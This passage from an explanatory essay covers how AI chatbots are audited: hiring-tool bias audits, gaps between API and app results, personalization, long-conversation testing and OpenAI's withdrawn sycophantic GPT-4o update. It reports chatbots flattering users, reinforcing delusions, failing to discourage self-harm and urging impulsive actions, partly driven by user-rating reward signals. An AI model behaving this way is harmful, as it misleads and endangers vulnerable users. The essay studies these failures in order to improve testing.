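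A more thorough remedy is to study how people use the system before deciding what to test. Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, call this a contextual audit. The auditor chooses one application of a system, watches and interviews the people who operate it, and reads its documentation and the research behind it. The auditor then designs a quantitative test, producing inputs as users do and judging outputs by how people use them.

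How people use a tool's outputs can change the conclusion of an audit. Harvey, Moss and colleagues cite research finding that caseworkers reduced some of the racial disparities of a tool for assessing child welfare cases by following it selectively. An audit of the tool alone would have overstated the bias in the final decisions. They also cite a study finding that judges rarely consulted a tool for predicting reoffending, so an audit of its scores would reveal little about sentencing.

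Harvey, Moss and colleagues studied motion capture, in which cameras track markers on a person's body and software infers the position of the skeleton underneath. Film and game studios use it to animate characters. The researchers spent a day training with practitioners at New York University, then ran experiments there for two weeks. The practitioners recalibrated the system when a figure on the screen looked "wonky", with a long neck or a twisted limb, and otherwise trusted it. They assumed that careful calibration and marker placement would give valid measurements for any body.

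Earlier research gave reason to doubt this, because developers had built such systems largely on data from a small number of thin, male cadavers. The auditors therefore tested whether the measurements held up across body size, sex and time. They recruited 24 people, dressed them in the studio's suits and followed its procedures for placing markers. Twelve came back for a second session about a month later.

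The auditors had no true values to compare the results with, because nobody can measure a living person's bones directly. They also used a tape measure but treated neither method as correct, an approach they call symmetry. The software and the tape mostly agreed equally well across different bodies, with no significant difference by sex. However, they diverged more on shoulder width for people with narrower shoulders, and more on height for taller people. Either method could be at fault. Harvey, Moss and colleagues call these results exploratory, and 24 participants are too few for firmer conclusions.

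The case also shows how hard it is to reproduce real use. The auditors had little experience placing markers, so the results mix their mistakes with the system's. The analysis also used only the first ten frames of each recording, when participants were standing still with their arms out, whereas a studio cares about the later frames, when they walked, jumped and bounced a ball. The fieldwork did help the auditors choose what to test, since without it they might not have learned that practitioners check measurements by eye.

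For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to sit with people as they use it, record what they type and what they do with the replies, and build the test from those records. This takes far more work than downloading a benchmark, and each test covers only one use.

### A legal audit: New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate an impact ratio, which is the selection rate of each sex or racial group divided by that of the group selected most often. For tools that score applicants, the share of each group scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

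The law seems to avoid the problem of artificial inputs. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an audit must use historical data, meaning data collected while employers were using the tool to assess real candidates. But these candidates need not be the employer's own:

| Employer's situation | Data the audit may use |
|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Other employers' historical data, or test data |
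| Has used it, but has too little data | Pooled historical data, if the employer contributes its own, or test data |
| Has used it and has enough data | Its own historical data, or pooled data to which it contributes; no test data |

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) leaves a lot of discretion over the data used in an audit. Employers that pool their data do not have to be filling the same type of job. An auditor may restrict the data to one region or period, though the audit should explain why. The auditor also decides when there is too little historical data, because the department has set no standard for statistical significance. For test data, the department requires only an explanation of where they came from.

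Pooling can hide a problem at a small employer. Suppose a large company selects 50 per cent of 4,900 men and 48 per cent of 4,900 women, while a small firm using the same tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The small firm's impact ratio is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. In the pooled data, the tool selects 2,490 of 5,000 men and 2,372 of 5,000 women, which gives a ratio of 0.95. The small firm may rely on that audit, because it contributed its 200 applicants. (These figures are invented, but the rule would allow it.)

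For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found opaque aggregation of data, problematic uses of test data and many applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the ratios because the department does not let them infer the missing information.

Missing demographic data can change the result. In an example from the rule, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The table omits another 250 people because their sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make this difference in the published audits.

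They also criticize the metrics for not representing how employers use the tools. For example, if equal shares of men and women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top tenth of applicants could be interviewing three times as many men as women.

Even complete records from the right employer cover only the people who applied. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*, note that an employer can satisfy the ratio by selecting 50 of 100 men and one of two women. They imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply, so equal selection rates conceal a higher standard for women. They propose also comparing the applicants with the wider population. Two of the three authors work for Eticas.ai, which develops auditing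 software along these lines, but their interest in the proposal does not affect the arithmetic.

The law's data are still closer to real use than the data in the chatbot audits described above, because they come from people applying for jobs. But the published ratio may describe a different employer's applicants, and official checks are unlikely to reveal this. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

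### Prompts taken from real conversations

Auditors can also test chatbots with prompts from real conversations. Wenting Zhao and colleagues built the dataset WildChat (2024) by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record the conversations, and collected about a million of them. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues used similar logs to build WildBench (2024), a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real users. Such prompts contain typos, leave out context and reflect what the user actually wanted, which an auditor would struggle to imitate.

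Prompts from real users have no answer key, so WildBench uses a language model to judge the replies against a checklist for each task. It also deliberately uses difficult tasks to separate strong models from weak ones, so its mix of requests differs from what a chatbot receives on an ordinary day.

Many people are missing from these logs. WildChat's users found the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site mainly for software developers, and agreed to let researchers publish what they typed. Someone with an embarrassing symptom or a confidential contract had good reason to go elsewhere. The logs also leave out people who do not use chatbots, including any who tried one and gave up. If a chatbot keeps misunderstanding questions that omit "is", people who write that way may leave or change their phrasing, and later logs will contain fewer of the prompts that expose the fault. The hiring data have the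 same flaw when a company's reputation keeps women from applying.

Logs also age, because people change their prompts as they gain experience.

Replaying a log is also difficult after the first message, because the user's later messages respond to what the original model said. Suppose a user asked which laptop to buy, the original model listed three, and the user replied, "The second one, but cheaper." If the new model asks about the user's budget instead, the recorded reply makes no sense. The tester can keep the old model's list in the conversation, but then the new model is continuing an exchange it would never have had. Testers can avoid this by scoring only the first reply, but they may then penalise a model for asking a question, even though the chatbot's questions made diagnoses more accurate in the trial of Fitbit users.

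## The model under test and the product people use

An auditor who has collected realistic prompts still has to choose where to send them, and most choose an API, which adds little to the model. A consumer chatbot surrounds the model with other software, and the company can change that software without renaming the model.

### From the text box to the screen

ChatGPT routes questions to different models, partly according to the user's plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), when GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October 2026, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got a version called Sol, while Free and Go users got one called Luna. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics might also go to a different model partway through a conversation. OpenAI ended most automatic switching for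 Plus and Pro users in September 2026 but kept it for safety purposes. An auditor who uses the API to test how a model answers someone in distress may therefore be testing a model that such a person would not reach.

Usage limits can also change which model a person gets. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced that paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking would get a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, instead.

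The product places a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company, ahead of the user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps do this in every conversation and that updates to these instructions do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. An auditor who copies the published text into an API request will therefore still test the model with different instructions from the ones many users get.

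The product may also add stored memories, the user's standing instructions and material from tools such as web search or a connected email account. Filters can interrupt the reply. OpenAI says its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra may pause or stop a conversation if an agent seems to have misread its instructions. Finally, the app displays the reply. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has been able to answer with diagrams and calculators as well as text, and to show the start of an answer while the model is still working on the rest. A tester would score only the finished answer, but a user who stops reading early may act on part of it.

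| Layer | Consumer chatbot | Plain API test | API and chat comparison of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Depends on plan, usage limits and safety checks | Auditor names the model | Same plan and network; hidden routing still possible |
| System prompt | Written by the company, often unpublished | None unless the auditor adds one | Present in chat; imitated in a separate API test |
| Memory and past chats | Often present | Absent | Switched off |
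| Tools | Web search, connected apps | Absent unless the auditor adds them | Switched off, or a request not to search |
| Filters | May stop or alter a reply | May differ from the app's | Not observable |
| Display | Formatted text, visuals, interactive elements | Raw text | Reduced to plain text |

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) finds that audits of language models focus on the capabilities of general models and on finished applications for particular fields, with much less attention to the layers in between.

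### Identical prompts by two routes

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of these layers by sending identical prompts to APIs and chat websites. The outcome in use may also depend on the model, user and history, so they tried to change only the product.

The researchers' software held each question until every chat window and API request was ready, then submitted them all within seconds, so that a model update could not explain a difference between chat and API answers. The researchers created new accounts on a single paid plan for each company, switched off memory and started every run in a fresh browser profile. They also turned off the tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They could not turn off web search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the chat window and the API, with a request not to use it. The software typed the prompts instead of pasting them because one website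 turned long pasted text into a file attachment.

Across about 102,000 replies, API scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher in accuracy and 2.1 points higher in test-retest agreement, which is the share of pairs of runs that were both right or both wrong. For example, if a model answers a question correctly in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so agreement on that question is 60 per cent.

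| System | Accuracy gap (API minus chat, points) | Agreement gap (points) | Largest accuracy gap on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 | 19.0 (WinoGrande) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 | 19.0 (AITA) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 28.4 (AITA) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 10.8 (AITA) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8.7 (TruthfulQA) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 11.0 (AITA) |
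| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 | 7.8 (AITA) |

The API scored significantly higher than the chat window in 40 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and significantly lower in two. The other 21 showed no significant difference. Both of the lower scores came from GPT-5.3 Instant, which did better in the chat window on the test of social stereotypes and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage.

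Much of the average gap comes from AITA, a test of sycophancy built from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post has a second version, told from the other side, in which the writer is in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the writer in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27 per cent of the pairs through the API and 56 per cent on the website. Across all seven systems, the average gap was about 12 points on AITA and 2.4 points on the other eight benchmarks. An audit of school mathematics could perhaps ignore the difference between the API and the website, but it matters for an audit of sycophancy, at least for these models.

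The route also affected which system looked better. On the stereotype test, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8 to 91.5 per cent, but lost to it on the website, by 90.8 to 93.9. The correlation between the API and chat rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.96 on a test of expert knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 per cent, and 0.11 on a test where every system scored between about 92 and 96 per cent. When scores are that close, chance can reorder them, so some of the disagreement would probably also appear between two API runs of the same test.

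GPT-5.4 Thinking scored an average of 5.0 points lower in chat than through the API, with every benchmark weighted equally. Wang and colleagues compare the effect of this switch to downgrading to an older model. It is similar in size to the difference between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant, which averaged 4.5 points through the API. But "downgrading" is the wrong word, because GPT-5.3 Instant, the older model, scored higher than GPT-5.4 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks.

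Wang and colleagues tested a reduced version of each chatbot, with memory and tools off and formatting stripped. The 3.4-point gap is what remained after they removed the most obvious differences, so the gap in ordinary use could be larger, smaller or reversed. With web search on, for example, a chatbot might well beat the bare API on factual questions.

They also describe the procedure inconsistently. In the main text, every question starts in a new chat, but in an appendix, the 200 stereotype questions follow one another in a single session. The difference probably matters little, because when they repeated the test for two systems with a new chat for each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1 per cent instead of 84.0 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.7 instead of 93.9.

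### Imitating the product through the API

The gap would be a minor problem if auditors could close it by adjusting the API. Wang and colleagues first tried adding system prompts. They tested the five systems for which they could find a publicly circulating prompt attributed to the company, though these prompts might have been incomplete or out of date.

The added prompts made the API less consistent, lowering its agreement from 97.2 per cent to 95.4, close to the chat websites' 94.8 per cent. They did not close the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues report that the gap's average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the 45 individual results they list gives 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, which supports the same conclusion.

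No general correction is available, because the system prompt moved some scores closer to the website's and others further away. On AITA, it moved GPT-5.4 Thinking from 84.8 per cent to 73.4, close to the website's 75.6, but it moved Claude Opus 4.6 from 79.2 to 88.0, further from the website's 68.1. On HellaSwag, GPT-5.3 Instant fell from 88.3 per cent to 63.0 with the system prompt, though it scored 91.3 on the website. The system prompt could still be a cause of the gap, because the texts tested may have been wrong. An outside auditor cannot tell whether it is without seeing the real instructions.

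Wang and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, as well as temperature and a related setting, which control the randomness of its word choice. Changing the randomness settings did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning did so in only one of eight. But they ran these tests on only two benchmarks, where the average gap for the four models involved was 2.4 points. They did not run them on AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest, so a reasoning setting could still explain part of those gaps.

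### Did both routes reach the same model?

The most serious doubt about the comparison is whether the website and the API ran the same model. The companies do not reveal exactly which version produces a reply in the app, so Wang and colleagues matched each chatbot with the closest API name they could find. They treat the remaining uncertainty as their main limitation.

OpenAI's own records show that a model can change while its name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT. It also cut the "Extended" setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. On 16 March, ten days after the comparison by Wang and colleagues began, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to change its tone. OpenAI specifies in some announcements that an update covers both ChatGPT and the API, but it did not do so in this one.

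The result on WinoGrande, a test of choosing which of two words fits a blank in a sentence, looks especially like a change of model. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94 per cent through the API and 75 per cent on the website. This gap varied far more between runs than any other in the study, with a standard error of 4.9 points across five runs. The runs should have been more alike if the website had always used the same model with the same instructions. A smaller model may have answered some of the questions, since OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.4 mini fallback during the study. That is only a guess, because Wang and colleagues limited their rate of questions and there is no record of which model replied. Without WinoGrande, the average gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking falls from 5.0 points to 3.3.

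Some paying users voiced a similar suspicion in August 2026. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, they complained that a mini model was answering under the label of a stronger one, and a reply said the team was looking into it. The complaints are weak evidence that this happened, but they illustrate how little users can verify.

Auditors who want to stay close to the app can use an OpenAI API name that follows it. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes this name as a pointer to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 November it moved to the latest model available to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. This brings the tested model closer to the one those users get, but the pointer will move again, so another auditor may be unable to repeat the test a month later. Auditors can test a dated version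 repeatedly, but the app will change models in the meantime, and both options leave out the app's other layers.

If the website used a different model, Wang and colleagues have not measured the effect of the interface on a fixed model. They have still shown that the API score was a poor guide to what subscribers got, which is usually what an auditor needs to know. But the cause matters for the remedy, since a company would fix a faulty system prompt and a misdirected request in different ways.

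Other comparisons also found differences between API and web or app results, but in no consistent direction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, whereas Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same on both in November 2025, but in another round its API score was a stable 75 while its web score averaged 5.5. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the API, despite the paper's hypothesis that the apps might have stronger safety restrictions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found differences in opposite directions for two ChatGPT models in conversations about delusions. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an API test shows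 the worst case.

### What a user's account adds

The comparison of benchmarks used only new chat accounts with memory switched off, but most people's accounts have a history. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) examines personalization, meaning changes in output that depend on what a system has stored or inferred about its user. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, in equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through their APIs.

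Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants, haircuts and companies. The researchers measured variety in several ways, including by counting the different suggestions in 100 replies. This count is 5 if every reply contains the same list and 500 if no suggestion recurs. On all nine prompts and every measure, replies in users' accounts varied more than replies from the API. When the prompt asked for companies, the API replies recommended Tesla 93 per cent of the time and Patagonia 91 per cent, compared with 35 and 37 per cent in users' accounts.

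An auditor who relied on the API would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was steering nearly all of these users towards the same few companies. The auditor would also miss any pattern in who got which recommendation, which is essential evidence when checking for discrimination. More variety is not in itself better or worse, because there is no correct list of companies.

The other four prompts did have correct answers. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of basic moral concepts. On one of the medical questions, users' accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that never appeared through the API. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had picked questions on which the models' answers already varied, to avoid ones with an obvious answer. The result therefore shows that a benchmark answer can change between the API and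 a user's account, but not how often this happens across a benchmark. Running a full benchmark through real accounts would have been too expensive, and they kept the survey to 13 prompts because more participants dropped out of longer surveys in the pilot.

It is also unclear how much of the variety came from personalization. The users' accounts differed from the API in both product and history, so the study compares f(m, p, u₀, h) with f(m, p₀, u₀, h₀), where the zeros stand for a bare API, no active user and no history. To isolate the effect of history, the researchers would also have needed f(m, p, u₀, h₀), the same chat window with no memory. In their later comparison, Wang and colleagues found that chat replies were less consistent even without personalization. The difference averaged only about two points, so it is unlikely to explain a fall from 93 to 35 per cent, but they measured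 it on questions with right answers, not on recommendations.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has let users choose whether a temporary chat draws on their memories, plugins and custom instructions. A study could now fairly easily have each participant ask the same question both ways. Apart from random variation, which the study could measure by repeating each question, differences between the answers would come mainly from the participant's stored data.

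The formula still has u₀ in it because pasting was artificial. The participants contributed real accounts, but they had not chosen the questions, may not have cared about the answers and did not follow them up. Someone who wanted a restaurant might have mentioned a budget or rejected the first list. It is unclear whether the artificial setup made personalization look weaker or stronger than it is. It could look weaker because a question unrelated to a person's earlier chats gives the system little relevant history to use, or stronger because users who state their preferences leave less for the system to infer. Wang, Ho and Koyejo acknowledge that their method falls short of authentic use. They recommend adding simulated users to benchmark tests, although the invented profiles they tried tended to produce even more variety than real accounts.

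### Can an auditor specify harm in advance?

Personalization also raises a problem that a larger sample of accounts would not solve. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that auditors often do not know what to look for when testing for experiential harms, meaning harms that users can themselves recognise and report feeling bad about. Cha thinks auditors wrongly assume that they can specify these harms without observing real interaction, that members of a demographic group experience them alike, and that they stay the same over time.

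Suppose a chatbot learns about a user's background and starts recommending dishes from that culture. A test without memory would miss this behaviour, because it appears only after the system has a history to work from. One user may find the recommendations thoughtful, while another from the same background finds them patronising. The first user may also come to see them as a stereotype later. Cha cites psychological studies that support both possibilities, finding that people's circumstances and knowledge of history affect whether they perceive a remark as harmful or racist. Cha offers no new data from chatbot users, so it remains uncertain how common such changes are.

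Cha argues that giving a system enough data to learn what each person finds harmful would burden some users more than others. People whose views match the defaults would have little to correct, while others would have to put up with bad replies, object to them and reveal more about themselves, with no assurance that anything would change. Cha would instead let users mark a reply as harmful when they receive it and, if they want, adopt or reject descriptions that other users have written, without treating any of these as definitive for a group.

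Auditors can, however, specify many harms beforehand. Cha sets aside slurs, explicit stereotypes and overt abuse, which most people agree are harmful. Plenty of other failures are as easy to define, such as giving a shopper the wrong answer about whether a jacket is machine washable, or advising someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room. These are errors whatever the user feels about them. Group averages can also expose problems with personalization. Cha cites research in which GPT recommended *Black Panther* more often to people with names associated with Black Americans, a pattern researchers can find only by comparing groups.

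Some of Cha's most serious examples, including suicides after prolonged use of chatbots, fit this reply better than they fit the original argument. An auditor can classify a chatbot message that encourages suicide as harmful without help from users, but getting the system to produce one may take weeks of conversation and a particular history. So the claim that auditors cannot define a harm in advance is separate from the claim that they cannot find it with isolated prompts. The second claim applies much more widely, even to harms that everyone agrees on, and auditors can respond to it with longer and more realistic tests while keeping a fixed definition.

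Cha's argument is most persuasive for ambiguous cases, but there it conflicts with the requirement that auditors state what they expect of a system. If each user defines harm and may later revise the definition, a company cannot know beforehand what it has to avoid, and a regulator would struggle to show a breach. Cha concedes that disagreement and change are hard to measure cleanly and raise difficult questions about accountability. Users' reports would probably be most useful for discovering problems, some of which auditors could then turn into fixed tests.

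### What auditors would need to see

Auditors need realistic accounts to test a personalized product properly, but such accounts now hold very revealing personal data. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect bank accounts, credit reports, health records and email. More than 70 per cent of people using the health feature allowed ChatGPT to draw on that data without asking each time. An auditor with access to such an account would see why the chatbot answered as it did, but would also see much of the owner's private life.

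Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to give researchers either anonymized user profiles or synthetic ones with a similar distribution, and to explain how personalization works. Removing names may not be enough to make a profile anonymous, because a job, a town and an illness can together identify someone. Well-made synthetic profiles don't directly expose anyone, but auditors have to trust the company they are auditing to include cases that might reflect badly on it.

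Participants can also keep control of their accounts and share only the replies, as the 800 users did. This exposes much less, but a reply can still reveal private information. If someone asks for dinner ideas and the chatbot suggests meals suitable for kidney disease, the reply discloses the illness. The auditor still cannot see which memory led to the suggestion, or whether any memory did. The privacy risk is greatest for people with unusual histories because they are the easiest to identify, and an audit of personalization has the most reason to include them.

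## Behaviour that develops over a long conversation

Even in a new account with no stored memories, chatbot software normally sends the model the whole conversation each time the user writes. The model's third reply is therefore based on its first two replies as well as the user's three messages. A test that sends one prompt measures only the first reply.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a colleague took credit for her work and asks how to keep a record. The chatbot suggests a dated log. She reports that two people stopped talking when she walked in, and the chatbot adds an entry. She asks whether there is a pattern, and it sorts the entries under headings, including "exclusion". When she says a friend thinks she is reading too much into things, it replies that she doesn't have to justify her feelings to everyone. Finally, she asks for a resignation letter, and it writes a polite one.

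An assessor who saw only one of these replies and the message before it would probably pass the reply. But over five replies, the chatbot treated an ambiguous silence as evidence, never asked what else might explain it, helped her dismiss the one person who questioned this interpretation, and helped her leave her job.

Long conversations would contain more failures than short ones even if earlier replies had no effect on later ones, because they contain more replies. If each reply had an independent 5 per cent chance of endorsing a false belief, the chance of at least one endorsement in 20 replies would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. An auditor could calculate that from a single-turn test, but such a test cannot show whether the 5 per cent itself rises as earlier agreements build up in the input.

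There is fairly good evidence that a model's behaviour can get worse as a conversation gets longer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave newer models a transcript up to one of the user's messages and scored the next reply. When they included 350 more of the conversation's earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

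A model might behave worse in a longer conversation because it copies bad replies already in the transcript, so Moore and colleagues controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same kind of behaviour. An extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and reduced efforts to discourage harm by about four. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero.

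*Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined runs of replies that accepted the user's premises. In conversations with a delusional user, longer runs correlated with weaker safety intervention (−0.44). With a user who was distressed but not delusional, they correlated with slightly stronger intervention (+0.26). The paper describes each unchallenged turn as adding to a "narrative debt". But the correlation does not show that accepting the premises weakened later intervention, because a model that is bad at spotting delusions would both accept the premises and fail to intervene. Moore and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they varied the length of the history themselves.

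Because Moore and colleagues replayed recorded conversations, they could not show whether a newer model would have started the delusional spiral. When they reran GPT-4o, the model used in most of the original conversations, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3 per cent of replies, compared with 86.2 per cent in the originals. They expected a lower rate because they had selected harmful conversations, but the missing system prompts and memory may also have contributed.

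### Twenty turns with ChatGPT

To find out whether a chatbot will enter a spiral of delusion by itself, testers have to let each reply shape the next message. Peter Kirgis and colleagues did this in 56 conversations of 20 turns each for *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through the API and the chat interface, using the same 14 opening prompts in all four conditions. In one prompt, the user has slept for two hours and reports that lifts keep stopping at the floor they were thinking of.

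Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but should not start it. For the chat interface, research assistants copied the messages across by hand, using paid accounts and temporary chats.

Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. A reply with two moderate compliments and one strong endorsement of a delusion would score 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 for negative behaviour.

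| Average score per reply | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. The evidence for the ChatGPT-4o difference is much stronger. For ChatGPT-5, the gap in negative behaviour is 0.31, which is less than the standard error of either score and could easily be due to chance. The gap in positive behaviour is larger but also uncertain.

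Kirgis and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT-5 in the chat interface was sycophantic nearly once per turn. The average score was 0.78, and even a mild instance adds 1, so there were at most 0.78 instances per turn.

The turn-by-turn results are the best evidence for using long tests. In the chat interface, the two models reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. A test of three or four turns would have missed most of the difference between them. On the same behaviours, the gap between ChatGPT-4o's API and its chat interface started wide and closed after about turn 15.

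Averages can also hide when a behaviour occurs. In the chat interface, the two models scored almost the same on referring the user to help, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's started low and peaked near the end. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o spent five turns calming the user and recommending professional help, then escalated rapidly after about turn 7.

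Kirgis and colleagues prefer ChatGPT-5's pattern because they think referrals should increase as a user's delusions persist. However, Kimi K2 had instructions never to end the conversation. A real person who closed the app after five messages would have seen ChatGPT-4o's referrals at their most frequent and few of ChatGPT-5's.

The researchers also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results for the same 14 prompts that the benchmark Spiral-Bench published in mid-August. With GPT-5 as the grader, ChatGPT-5 scored about ten times higher for negative than for positive behaviour in August. In October the ratio was similar but reversed, with positive behaviour scoring higher. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed, which suggests that the reversal came from the ChatGPT-5 endpoint and not from the testing procedure. Some change was to be expected because OpenAI intended that endpoint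 to follow the model in ChatGPT, but an auditor who relied on the August result in October would have badly misjudged the endpoint's behaviour.

The study had only one conversation per prompt in each condition, and the prompts came from Spiral-Bench, not from real users. The graders agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours. Agreement was highest for referral to help, at 0.68, so the finding about timing is relatively reliable. It was only 0.09 for harmful advice, so those scores are close to useless. The main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

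The simulated user was not always believable. In one conversation it agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting as if from an ambulance and a hospital, although its instructions discouraged it from pretending to do things in real life. ChatGPT-5 went along with this. The temporary chats also had no memory of earlier sessions, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that such memory could make real chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions.

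### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months before those tests, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it soon withdrew as too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

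The update had gone through several kinds of testing:

| Test before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
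| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and its experts' impressions. It released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second account, published on 2 May, adds that the update had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. It also found cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory did so in general.

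OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural or personality problems block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try new models first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It committed to announcing even subtle changes in future, with their known limitations.

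OpenAI's accounts of this episode do not establish that tests need longer conversations, though people sometimes cite it as proof. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, short or long, and the problem was clear within two days. A set of single prompts about users' bad ideas might have caught it. The A/B test's failure is more surprising, because it had real users asking their own questions in the real product. But it measured whether they liked the replies, and people often like flattery, so a more realistic setting could not have corrected for that measure.

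### Newer tests of whole conversations

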